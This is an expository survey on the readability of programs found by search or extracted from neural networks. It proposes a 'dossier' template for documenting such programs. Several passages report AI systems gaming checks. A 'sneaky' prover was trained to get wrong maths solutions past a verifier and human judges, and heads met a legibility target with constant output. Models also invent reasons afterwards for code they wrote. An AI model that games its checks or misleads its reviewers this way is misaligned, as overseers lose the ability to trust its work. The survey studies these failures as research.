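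The programs have the same loop, the same five variables and almost the same number of lines, though the second has fewer symbols. The second program's variables hold the last five inputs, so anyone who wanted the sum of the last four could delete e from the output. In the first program, after two inputs, b holds twice the first input plus the second, minus 11, and there is no equally obvious edit that would make the program sum the last four.

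Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrain a transformer so that it converts directly into an equivalent Python program. The program is therefore guaranteed to match the model's behavior, and programmers can step through the code with an ordinary debugger. Friedman and colleagues call the programs "easy to interpret". In their example, one function is meant to fetch the preceding symbol. Its rules correctly match position 1 with 0, 2 with 1, and so on up to 8 with 7, but they also match position 0 with 7 and position 9 with 0. A reader can't tell from the function whether those two rules matter or are accidents of training.

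### The Breakout network that ignores the bricks

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) studies a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the network's 20,486 weights directly in a single reply, so the network had never been trained.

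The researchers gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the network's weights and the game's rules and source code, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points across 1,000 games, the same as the network.

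The models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Both found two units that detect the ball's direction and four that compute its landing column, which the next layer uses to steer the paddle. Neither found any connection to the bricks. This predicts that rearranging the bricks without moving the ball or paddle would not change the network's next move. Someone who had only watched the network score 500 points might well assume that it was aiming at the bricks.

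This account matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network, which is evidence that the programs match the network's steps as well as its outputs. Researchers rarely have such a description to compare with an extracted program.

The network was unusually easy to decompile, though. Only 815 of its weights are non-zero, whereas training gives nearly every weight a non-zero value. It uses six of the 32 units in its first layer, and its large weights make later units act like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues describe the network as a compiled program, so Astra and Opus were recovering a program that Astra had put into it.

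Trained networks were harder to read in a separate test, in which Astra saw only the weights and had no tools. The researchers trained networks on three games, and Astra mostly worked out the layout of the board but not the rules. For example, it recognised Whac-A-Mole all three times but thought the player hits a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to training.

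The project took three days, and Astra and Opus wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed. The researchers did not enforce the ban on running the network, although another AI agent later found no breach. They summarise the decompiled programs in a few sentences. Readers find this summary clear, but this does not show that the Python is equally clear.

### Programs found by evolutionary search

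Evolutionary search can produce programs that solve a problem directly instead of explaining a neural network. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model writes new versions of a function, a computer scores them, and the model uses the best ones as starting points for more versions. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a function that builds a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

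The mathematicians did learn from the code. While studying a program for a related construction, they noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They then searched only for constructions with that symmetry and improved a bound on how fast cap sets can grow. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, said he learned something from studying the programs and found them conceptually richer than a list of numbers.

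This is stronger evidence than a mere claim that code is readable, because the team used what they had read to find something new. But the experts were describing their own success, and their account doesn't show how often they studied a program and learned nothing. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the approach to longer programs. Its developers, who knew the system well, preferred one of its rules for scheduling work in Google's data centres to a neural network for practical reasons, including that engineers could read and debug the rule.

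### What each project measured

An asterisk marks projects whose authors assert that the programs are readable or interpretable but report no test of readers.

| System | Measure of faithfulness | Program size | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RASP, Huang and colleagues | Same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs | Three or four lines in the simplest cases, plus learned functions and tables | None* |
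| Attention-head programs, Hayes and colleagues | Overlap with the head's weights; effect of replacing the head | One Python function per head | None* |
| Discrete Transformer, Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy and size of errors on the task | About 20 lines in printed examples, or one formula after simplification | None* |
| Breakout decompilation, Goworek and colleagues | Same move in all 49,189 states tested | Not stated | None* |
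| MIPS, Michaud and colleagues | 100% accuracy on the task | About 10 to 15 lines in printed examples | None* |
| Transformer Programs, Friedman and colleagues | Identical to the network by construction | A set of rules for each attention head | None* |
| FunSearch | Not applicable; the search scores the program's results | One function | No controlled test; mathematicians on the team reported what they learned |
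| AlphaEvolve | Not applicable; the search scores the program's results | From one function to a longer program | None* |

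## Can a search be made to produce readable programs?

None of the systems in that table rewarded a program for what a reader could do with it. Researchers have tried to make programs more readable by sharing code between them, adding names, letting users steer the search, and training models against a stand-in for the reader.

### A shared library

Programmers often move recurring code into a shared function. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) automates this in a three-step loop.

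1. A language model and an enumerative search, which tries candidates systematically, look for programs that solve a set of tasks.
2. A tool called Stitch looks for functions that make the collected programs shorter.
3. A language model sees each new function in use and writes a name and a description for it.

The loop then starts again with the new library. For a set of programs Π, Stitch picks the function f that minimises

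|f| + Σ |π rewritten to use f|, summed over the programs π in Π

This resembles the two-part code, with the function as part of the hypothesis. In one set of tasks, the programs edit words, for instance by replacing every vowel with "s". The first line below does this without a library, in simplified notation. The second uses a function that Stitch extracted, and the third uses the same function after it was given a name.

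```
replace(word, or('a', or('e', or('i', or('o', 'u')))), 's')
replace(word, fn_42, 's')
replace(word, vowel_regex, 's')
```

The expression for a vowel has nine symbols, counting each letter and each "or" as one. Three programs that each write it out use 27 symbols for it. With a library, they need nine for the definition and one for each use, or 12 in total. Defining the function saves symbols only if it is used at least twice, so Stitch would not keep the staircase subroutine from Ho and colleagues' study, which ran only once.

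The second line is much shorter than the first but harder to read, because it omits the five vowels, which were the clue to what the program does. Combining unnamed functions makes programs even harder to read. For example, the program that adds "s" after each consonant is `fn_49('s', not(fn_42), word)`, and a reader has to look up two definitions to understand it.

The language model also did worse when the functions it had to use were unnamed. This table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

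| Set-up | Editing words | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model and enumerative search, named library (LILO) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

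Names recovered less than half of the loss on word editing and none of it on drawing. Grand and colleagues put the word-editing loss at 30.6 points, but that figure compares the best runs, and the averages differ by 22.9. When both sides used enumerative search, the library made a real difference only on drawing, and even that 11-point lead is uncertain because LILO's runs varied so widely. The reader in this test was Codex, an early code-writing model, so the scores are only weak evidence of what people would find hard.

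Some of the names were also poor. In the drawing library, two functions that draw polygons were named for moving and rotating in a loop, and one function was wrongly described as doubling the length of the sides. The model names functions in sequence and is given its earlier answers, so a mistake can spread. LILO also rebuilds its library from scratch in every round, which lets it drop poor functions, but a person who had learned the old library might have to relearn parts of it.

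### Catching a wrong name

*Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes NomNom, a system that tests a function name before anyone sees it. The paper uses programs from DreamCoder, an earlier library-learning system, including one that sorts a list in a roundabout way. To fill place n, the program keeps every number that has fewer than n smaller numbers in the list, then takes the largest of those. For the third place in [9, 2, 7, 1], it keeps 2, 7 and 1 and takes 7. The function that takes the largest number is called only "g2". Given only the code, GPT-3.5 suggested the name "getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue".

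NomNom works as follows.

1. Run the program on the user's examples and log what goes into and comes out of the function.
2. Show a language model the code and the log, and ask for a name.
3. Give a second language model only the name and the types of the inputs and outputs, and ask it to write the function.
4. Put the new function into the program. If the program still gets the user's examples right, accept the name. Otherwise try again, up to 20 times.

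The name "findLargestElement" passed this round-trip test. "First item" would fail, because the program would sort [9, 2, 7, 1] into [1, 2, 2, 9]. But if the user's only example had been [9, 7, 2, 1], "first item" would have passed too, because the largest of the numbers kept always comes first in that list. A search could in principle use the test as a training signal as well as a filter.

The researchers tried several versions on 344 functions and counted a name as correct if its spelling was close to one they had written themselves.

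| Version | Functions given a name | Correct, of those named | Correct, of all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 82% | 24% | 20% |
| Code and log | 97% | 60% | 58% |
| Code, log and check, without retries | 42% | 82% | 34% |
| NomNom, which also retries and names the simplest functions first | 76% | 79% | 59% |

The log accounts for nearly all of the gain in correct names, while the check reduces wrong names from about 39% of all functions to about 17%. In one run without retries, the check caught 121 of 146 wrong names but also threw out 82 of 198 good ones. Some of the names counted as wrong were fine. For example, the scoring rejected "countElementsMatchingValue" because the reference name was "countOccurrencesOfK". On the other hand, Nazari and colleagues had left out eight programs that they could not explain themselves, the ones readers most need help with.

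When 18 students explained four of the programs, they scored 76% with NomNom's names and 18% with names GPT-3.5 had produced from the code. All 12 of the GPT-3.5 names were nonsensical or misleading, and no student saw neutral names, so the gap combines the benefit of good names with the harm of bad ones. Students also complained that the programs did simple things in complicated ways. Good names explain the roundabout sorting method but don't simplify it.

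### Letting the user steer

Users can also take part while the search is still running. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, worked with a tool that searches for regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings and reject others. Such tools usually report only success or failure. Zhang and colleagues added three views of the candidates already tried: a chart of how many of the user's examples each one satisfied, a sample of representative candidates, and a tree that groups candidates by structure. Users could mark a branch of the tree to be tried first or never again.

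In the paper's example, a user wants a pattern for comma-separated numbers such as "1,23,5". She first gives valid strings that all contain an 8 and a 9, and the tool offers patterns such as "ends with 8 or 9". She adds examples and steers the search through the tree until it returns five patterns that fit every example. Four are still wrong because they accept almost anything after a comma. She can tell which one is right only by reading or testing the patterns.

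Zhang and colleagues tested the views on 18 Harvard students, 16 of them graduate students. Each had 20 minutes for a task with the views and 20 minutes for a different task without them. Eleven students reached a correct pattern with the views and five without, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.09). On the two harder tasks, five of 12 attempts succeeded with the views and none of 12 without (p = 0.04). The researchers separated out these tasks after finding that the overall result was not significant, which weakens the evidence. They did have a basis for choosing them, though, because the ordinary tool could not solve either task on its own in 100 minutes.

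The views take up attention, and some students felt overloaded by the number of ways to steer. Three of the seven who failed with the views were close to the right pattern when time ran out. Three students complained about having to keep guiding the tool when they believed they already knew the answer. Their complaint suggests that they had learned something from watching the search, but the study measured only whether the tool produced a correct pattern. Students were not asked to predict what the pattern would accept or to change it for a new purpose.

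### Training against a small checker

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small language model as a reader during training. This "verifier" judged the solutions that a larger model, the "prover", wrote to school maths problems. Each round of training had two stages.

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds.
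2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier believed. In the sneaky role it earned most for incorrect ones that the verifier believed.

The sneaky solutions from one round became training material for the next verifier, so the helpful prover had to satisfy an increasingly careful reader.

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the prover-verifier game, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, and the prover solved substantially more problems than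 that model. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

They suggest that a model might avoid the tax by reasoning however it likes and then writing a separate proof for the reader. For generated programs, the equivalent would be to leave the search unchanged and produce an explanation afterwards. But then someone has to check that the explanation is faithful to the program.

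The method also depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers. Programming problems often meet this condition because a computer can run the programs against tests. However, the contractors judged maths solutions, and readers of code may need different help.

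### A network that is legible by definition

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, builds a definition of legibility into the network instead of training against a reader. The definition concerns an attention head's value, the list of numbers that the head passes on, which Hayes and colleagues' programs leave out. In an ordinary transformer, a single number has no meaning of its own. Oskin squeezes each one into the range from 0 to 1, so that 1 can mean that a particular feature is present at a word and 0 can mean that it is absent. Penalties during training push the numbers towards 0, towards the nearer end of the range, or both.

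Each position in the list is a channel. Oskin counts a channel as legible, or "selective", if it meets two conditions on a sample of text:

- its variance is at least 0.003, so it responds to the text
- it is within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on more than half of the word fragments

Between 38% and 62% of channels qualified, depending on the design and the penalties. Oskin named some of these channels based on the words that activated them most. One responds to "body", "mind" and "love", and another to "businesses" and "taxes". About half could be clearly interpreted this way. The paper reports no test with other readers.

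A channel can meet both conditions without being a usable detector. For example, its value might be 0 on 60% of word fragments and 0.12 on the rest. Its variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.12², or about 0.0035, so it would qualify even though its value never comes near 1. The trained networks may have this problem. In one design, the version with the highest share of selective channels (59%) had only 0.1% of values above 0.9. For a second design, Oskin treats figures of 0.2% to 0.9% as a sign that the detectors are dead.

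Oskin also combined these heads with a layer whose units carry out named logical operations, such as "A and not B". After one pass through the training data, the combined models predicted the last word of a passage correctly 24.5% to 26.6% of the time, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary model. Oskin concludes that legibility did not measurably reduce performance. After a second pass, the ordinary model reached 27.5% and the two most readable models 26.4% and 26.2%. The ordinary model was also ahead on the paper's other two measures. Oskin trained each model only once, and at a small size (125 million parameters), so legibility may not reduce performance at all, or it may start to do so with further training.

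A reader may also learn nothing from a named operation. For example, one unit raises the probability of superlatives such as "best" and "worst". Its operation is "A and not B", where A and B both respond to determiners (words such as "the" and "my"). Oskin does not claim to know why this combination leads to superlatives.

### When the stand-in is satisfied and the reader is not

Stitch, the small verifier and Oskin's two conditions all substitute for a human reader. One objection is that a search will satisfy these substitutes in whatever way is easiest, which may not help people.

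Models have already met readability targets in ways that defeated their purpose. Before settling on his design, Oskin tried to make each head legible by having its output translate directly into words. The heads met this requirement with a constant output that reflected how common each word is in general and ignored the input text. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure by training new provers only to raise the verifier's score. They counted an attack as successful if the prover scored highly with fewer than one in five answers correct. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, these attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round of the game.

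One reply is that people can test the results periodically, outside the training, and developers can change the objective when readers start to struggle. In the maths experiment, Kirchner and colleagues had contractors judge solutions from three points in the correctness-only training, and legibility clearly declined. They never fed these judgments back into the training, so the experiment shows that human tests can detect the problem, but not that they can fix it.

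Human testers can also be fooled. In a pilot study, contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes as it improved, though the researchers say the study had design flaws. If developers keep whatever readers approve of, they may select for programs and explanations that are convincing but wrong. The tests therefore need to include faults that the organisers know about but don't disclose to readers.

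Even a good test can mislead developers who use it repeatedly to choose a search objective. Suppose they try 20 objectives, and readers have a 70% chance of success on any task with each. If each objective is tested on 50 independent tasks, chance alone will raise the best score to about 82% on average. Developers who keep that objective will think they have made programs clearer, and will discover the mistake only if they test it again on new tasks.

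## What should a dossier on a generated program contain?

Whatever objective developers give a search, the program it finds comes without an explanation, so someone has to write one. A dossier is a file on one generated program. It records what the program does, how it works, where it applies, what evidence supports these claims and what remains doubtful.

There seems to be no standard format for a dossier on a generated program. The closest work deals with ordinary code. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) describes a system that turns existing documentation standards into a list of criteria, which a language model uses to document each part of a codebase. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) uses a fixed template, but for specifications that a language model writes before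 any code exists. According to that paper, published accounts of such specifications in real use are rare.

The template below therefore combines one element from each of four precedents. Nobody has tested its fields as a set.

### What the precedents contribute

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose that every claim about a neural network's mechanism should link to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on, down to individual plots. If one of these proves false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. They illustrate the need with an invented audit in which researchers say they have found the components that let a model recognise urgent heart-attack cases. Auditors inspect the data and reproduce the main plots without finding a problem, but then notice that the study measured success only by the probability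 of the label "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the components have almost no effect, or the opposite effect. The central claim fails because of the choice of measure, which a summary such as "experiments confirm this" would have hidden.

This is a proposal, and the online platform that would track the links does not exist yet. Lan and colleagues also warn that no map of a claim's dependencies is complete, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

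Engineers of safety-critical systems write assurance cases, which consist of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. People often leave out the argument. For example, Massalin's tests of the sign function are good evidence that the program is correct for small numbers, but extending that claim to all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs requires an argument about how the instructions work.

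A model card is a short document that developers publish with a machine-learning model to state the model's intended uses and limits. Programs extracted from networks need the same statement. For example, some of Huang and colleagues' programs only had to match their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols, so a dossier on one of them should give that limit.

The fourth precedent is a log. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that explain the features inside other language models. For each candidate explanation, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the explanation on seven measures, then revises it. The system logs every prompt, score and intervention. When different explanations do about equally well,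 it reports all of them. For one feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had almost the same average rank.

The log is a better precedent for a dossier than the results, which are weak evidence that revision improves explanations. Up to four revisions competed with each original, and if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A revision beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

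### Nine fields

| Field | What it contains | Error it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the program does, in a sentence or two | A mistaken idea of the program's purpose |
| Mechanism | What each step does, and why the steps together give the result | A wrong account of how the program reaches right answers |
| Names and constants | The meaning of every variable and number, including any change of meaning | A value with two uses, or a misleading name |
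| Range of validity | The inputs and uses for which the claims hold | Claims that go beyond the evidence |
| Predictions | Specific results that would prove the explanation wrong, including the effects of edits | An explanation vague enough to fit anything |
| Counterexamples | Known failures, and how hard anyone has looked for them | Hand-picked successes |
| Rival explanations | Other accounts that fit the same evidence, and a test that separates them | Settling for the first plausible story |
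| Provenance | How the program arose, who or what wrote the dossier, and where the evidence is | Invented reasons and untraceable tests |
| Open doubts | What nobody has checked or understood | Gaps that fluent writing conceals |

In the dossier for the changing-room program, the entry for "10" and "37" under names and constants would give the reason for the two exceptions. The 25-bit program does not include that reason.

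### A dossier for the sign function

Here is Massalin's program again, followed by a complete dossier.

```
add.l  d0,d0
subx.l d1,d1
negx.l d0
addx.l d1,d1
```

1. Function: given a whole number n in d0, the program leaves 1 in d1 if n is positive, −1 if n is negative and 0 if n is zero.
2. Mechanism: the program starts with 1 if n is not zero (otherwise 0), and subtracts 2 if n is negative. To do this, the first instruction copies the sign of n into the carry. The second uses the carry to put −1 in d1 if n is negative, and 0 if not. The third sets the carry if n is not zero. The fourth doubles d1 and adds the carry, so a negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1.
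3. Names and constants: d0 holds n, then 2n, then a value that the program never uses. d1 holds −1 or 0, then the answer. The carry means "n is negative" until the third instruction, and "n is not zero" after it. The "x" in subx, negx and addx means that the instruction also uses the incoming carry. The program contains no constants.
4. Range of validity: all signed 32-bit numbers, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, on the Motorola 68020. The starting value of d1 does not matter. The program overwrites n, so anyone who needs n afterwards must keep a copy.
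5. Predictions: starting with 77 in d1 changes no answers. Deleting the third instruction makes the program return 0 for every positive number and changes nothing else. Replacing negx with neg, which ignores the incoming carry, changes the answer for only one input: −2,147,483,648 then gives −2.
6. Counterexamples: none within the range, where the mechanism covers positive numbers, negative numbers and zero. Outside it, a 16-bit −5 with zeros in front of it looks like 65,531 and gives 1. The unsigned number 3,000,000,000 gives −1.
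7. Rival explanations: Massalin says that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 is not zero at that point. This fits every input except −2,147,483,648, for which it predicts an answer of −2. The program returns −1.
8. Provenance: Massalin's superoptimizer found the program by trying sequences of instructions in order of length, and Massalin published it in 1987. The search had no reasons for its choice beyond length and passing the tests. The mechanism above is a later reconstruction from the instructions.
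9. Open doubts: nobody repeated the search for this dossier, so the claim that no shorter program exists depends on Massalin's. The predictions follow from the processor's rules, not from a run on a real 68020. Nobody has tested whether readers can use the dossier.

The entry on rival explanations matters to anyone who edits the program. An editor who believed Massalin's account could replace negx with the simpler neg. The program would still pass on every test input Massalin lists, but it would be wrong for one input in 4,294,967,296.

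### The same program, badly explained

The following version is shorter and reads more smoothly.

1. This elegant routine computes the sign of any number in just four instructions.
2. It begins by doubling the input, which the search preferred to a slower comparison.
3. The carry then holds the sign until the end of the program.
4. Next, the routine negates the input so that it can treat positive and negative numbers symmetrically.
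5. The final instruction combines these results into the answer.
6. Thorough testing has revealed no counterexamples.
7. The routine should perform well in most situations.

| Sentence | Defect | Field that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Any number" includes unsigned numbers, for which the program can fail | Range of validity |
| 2 | The search had no such preference; the writer made up a motive | Provenance |
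| 3 | If the carry still held the sign at the end, the program would return 0 for 5 | Names and constants |
| 4 | The program never uses the negated value, only the carry that the instruction sets | Mechanism |
| 5 | This would be true of almost any program | Mechanism |
| 6 | The writer names no tests and doesn't say where anyone looked for failures | Provenance; counterexamples |
| 7 | No result could contradict it | Predictions |

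The writer also left out rival explanations and open doubts. Sentence 4 is the easiest to believe because it matches the instruction's name. Someone who ran the program on ordinary signed numbers would find sentence 1 right every time, which might make the other six seem more trustworthy.

A template can't prevent this kind of writing, since anyone can fill nine fields with empty sentences. But it makes empty answers easier to spot, because "should perform well in most situations" clearly doesn't answer "what result would prove this explanation wrong?"

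### Can a program's theory be written down?

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that documents can never contain everything that a program's maintainers need. He borrows a sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For Naur, this theory is the main product of programming, and documentation is secondary. A programmer who has the theory knows more than the documents contain in three areas:

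- how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world
- why each part is the way it is
- how best to change the program when the world changes.

Naur's argument is clearest when a program has to be changed. To fit a new demand into the program, a programmer must notice that the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or wines. He concludes that the theory exists only in people, and that rebuilding it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

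Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the first. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within that structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

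This is better evidence that reading documentation is not enough than that writing down a theory is impossible. According to Naur, the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second group overlooked, so the first group had written down this part of the theory and the second group failed to apply it. Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. Its most experienced programmers diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not imagine further documentation that would help them. But they had worked on the system full time for years, so they were not the readers who needed it. Jimmy Miller, in an online essay on Naur, calls the claim that nobody could express a theory the "incommunicability thesis", and notes that it has won less praise than the rest of Naur's view.

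Naur calls a program dead when the team that held its theory breaks up. Nobody ever held a theory of a program found by search, so its readers have no one to ask and no original theory to recover. The only answer to "why is negx here?" is what negx does for the result, and a dossier can state that in full. Naur would rather have a new team solve the problem afresh than revive a dead program. That is good advice for the sign function if speed doesn't matter, because the C version takes three lines. It doesn't work for a program extracted from a neural network, because a new program that did the same task would not explain the network.

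He also thinks that people learn a theory mainly by doing the relevant work under guidance, as they learn to write or to play an instrument. A dossier's predictions can provide some of this practice if readers cover the answers, work out what deleting negx would do, and then check.

Two other proposals from the mid-1980s are more hopeful about writing, though neither is a reply to Naur. In *Literate Programming*, Donald Knuth urges programmers to concentrate on explaining to people what they want the computer to do. The programmer writes the explanation and the code together, in whatever order suits the reader. One tool then "weaves" the files into a readable document and another "tangles" them into code that runs, as John D. Cook describes in *Literate programming*. On the web page for his anthology on the subject, Knuth claims that such programs are more robust and easier to maintain, but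 gives no evidence there.

Knuth's method records the programmer's theory while the programmer still has it, which could cover the first two of Naur's areas. When a program is found by search, no one has such a theory to record. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, therefore start from the code. They use fixed rules to translate most of a Python program into structured English, because a language model's free summary might omit the detail that is wrong. A language model still writes the English for some parts, such as calls to software libraries.

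Two experienced programmers examined bugs in code by two language models to see whether readers could recognise them from these English translations. They judged that 156 of 191 bugs from one model and 169 of 203 from the other were recognisable. The programmers had also seen the error messages and test cases, so ordinary readers would probably spot fewer. The full system, which also points users to suspicious lines, greatly increased the share of programs that passed their tests, but most of that evidence comes from users simulated by language models that could see a correct solution. The main study with real people had eight participants.

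A literal translation also helps less when the code is obscure. For the sign function, it would give lines such as "subtract d1 plus the carry from d1", which are accurate but leave the carry's meaning unexplained. They fill in part of the mechanism field and leave names and constants blank.

In *A Rational Design Process* (1985), Parnas and Clements concede that nobody designs software in a fully rational way, because clients don't know exactly what they want, designers discover facts too late, and people make mistakes. They advise designers to fake a rational process by writing the documents that an ideal one would have produced. They expect these documents to protect a project when staff leave, whereas Naur expects them to fail at this. Both papers argue from experience, and neither compares teams with and without such documents.

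A dossier can borrow two of their rules. Writers should use the "open doubts" field to mark missing information as missing instead of leaving it out. They should also organise the document so that readers can look things up, because readers who can't find a fact can't tell whether it is absent.

The mechanism in the sign dossier is a fake in this sense. A designer might have derived the program from "Start with 1 if n is not zero, and subtract 2 if n is negative", but it was actually found by a search. The fake is harmless as long as the provenance field records this.

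### When a language model writes the dossier

Designers who follow Parnas and Clements know they are tidying up the history of their design. When a language model explains a program, its account may read like a record of how it found the program even if it has no such record. If a separate search produced the code, the model has no more information about where it came from than any other reader. If the model wrote the code itself, it may still generate its reasons afterwards, and a convincing derivation is not evidence that the model followed it.

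This matters much more for some fields than for others. Anyone can check a claim about mechanism, such as that negx sets the carry for every nonzero number, no matter who makes it or how they arrived at it. In the Breakout project, GPT-6 Astra's description of its own network was useful because researchers could compare it with the weights. But nothing in the program can confirm a claim such as "I doubled the input because comparisons are slow." For provenance, the dossier should therefore rely on logs of the prompts, candidates and tests, and label any other account of the program's origin as unverified.

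Logs have limits too. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, language models write the explanations and the test prompts and supply several of the scores. If a model explains a feature wrongly, it may write tests based on the same error, and the log will then record that the wrong explanation passed.

The dossier should also separate what the user asked for from what the model assumed. Among the bugs that Yuan and colleagues judged recognisable in English, the most common cause, at 44% to 47%, was a request that left something open. The model had filled the gap with a plausible guess, such as silently returning a default value where the user wanted an error message. A model that documents its own code could easily present such a guess as a requirement. If someone asks for the locker program without mentioning numbers above 63, and the code reports locker 64 as closed, the dossier should list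 this as the model's assumption so that the user can object.

Finally, a language model will usually fill in every field of a template, so the instructions should allow "unknown" as an answer. *Reversa* (2026), which describes a system for reconstructing the documentation of old software, cites Macke and Doyle's finding that incorrect documentation can harm language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation does not necessarily do so. People may react differently, but they can at least see from an "unknown" entry where to look for themselves.

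## What can be checked without human raters?

A dossier can admit what nobody knows and still contain mistakes. Computers can find some of these mistakes before anyone reads the dossier by checking that it, its program and the system it explains agree with one another. Each check compares two things, so it misses any error that both share.

### Comparing dossiers

The simplest checks need only the dossier. A script can confirm that every register and constant in the program has an entry under "names and constants", and that no known counterexample falls inside the stated range of validity.

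If several dossiers use the same format, a script can also compare their claims about shared parts. Suppose a second program calculates absolute values by running Massalin's sign program and then multiplying d0 by d1. Its dossier states that d0 still holds n when the sign program ends, but the sign program's dossier states that the program overwrites n. The script can report this contradiction without determining which dossier is right. Here the sign program's dossier is right. For n = 5, d0 ends up holding −10, so the second program returns −10 instead of 5.

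There seem to be no published tests of such checks on dossiers. The closest example is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which ran two scripts on its own results. One recalculated the main figures from the raw data and passed all 36 checks. The other confirmed that every number in the text matched a stored result. Scripts like these catch mistyped figures but not wrong conclusions drawn from correct figures. Similarly, a dossier that repeated Massalin's mistake about negx in every field would pass, because its fields would all agree.

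### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

A round-trip test compares the dossier with the program. NomNom uses one to check function names. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) applies the idea to whole programs, using GPT-4 in three roles.

1. An explainer reads the program and describes what it does in plain English, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
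2. A verifier checks that the explanation follows these rules, and asks for another if it doesn't.
3. A reconstructor sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and writes a program.

A computer then runs both programs in the same situations. One version of the score is the proportion of situations in which they choose the same action.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, the same researchers scored programs that play the strategy game MicroRTS or control Karel, a simulated robot used for teaching. They then padded the programs with code that has no effect, such as a snippet that gives harvesting orders only to units that can't harvest. The scores fell as they added more padding.

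| Padding | MicroRTS | Karel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Short snippets | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Longer snippets | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Padding makes a program longer, so this result is weak evidence about programs that are short and obscure. The 2023 paper had better examples because it compared ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. In one pair, the ordinary program is 13 lines long and the obscure one is a single line. Bashir and colleagues report that the score consistently ranked less interpretable programs lower. Treating shorter programs as clearer would have ranked this pair the wrong way round.

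The follow-up also compared the scores with people's answers. Participants rated how interpretable each program was, then picked the video that showed its behaviour. These are the results for the 33 people who read the Karel programs.

| Program | Round-trip score | Mean rating out of 5 | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% |
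| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% |

The correlation with people's ratings was 0.45, but the correlation with choosing the right video was only 0.20. For MicroRTS, with 60 participants, the figures were 0.28 and 0.13. People did nearly as well on Seeder as on Maze, although the round-trip test almost completely failed on Seeder. Some participants said they could rule out the wrong videos for Seeder, so 66% may overstate how well they understood it. The correlations come from only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs, so a different set of programs could give quite different figures.

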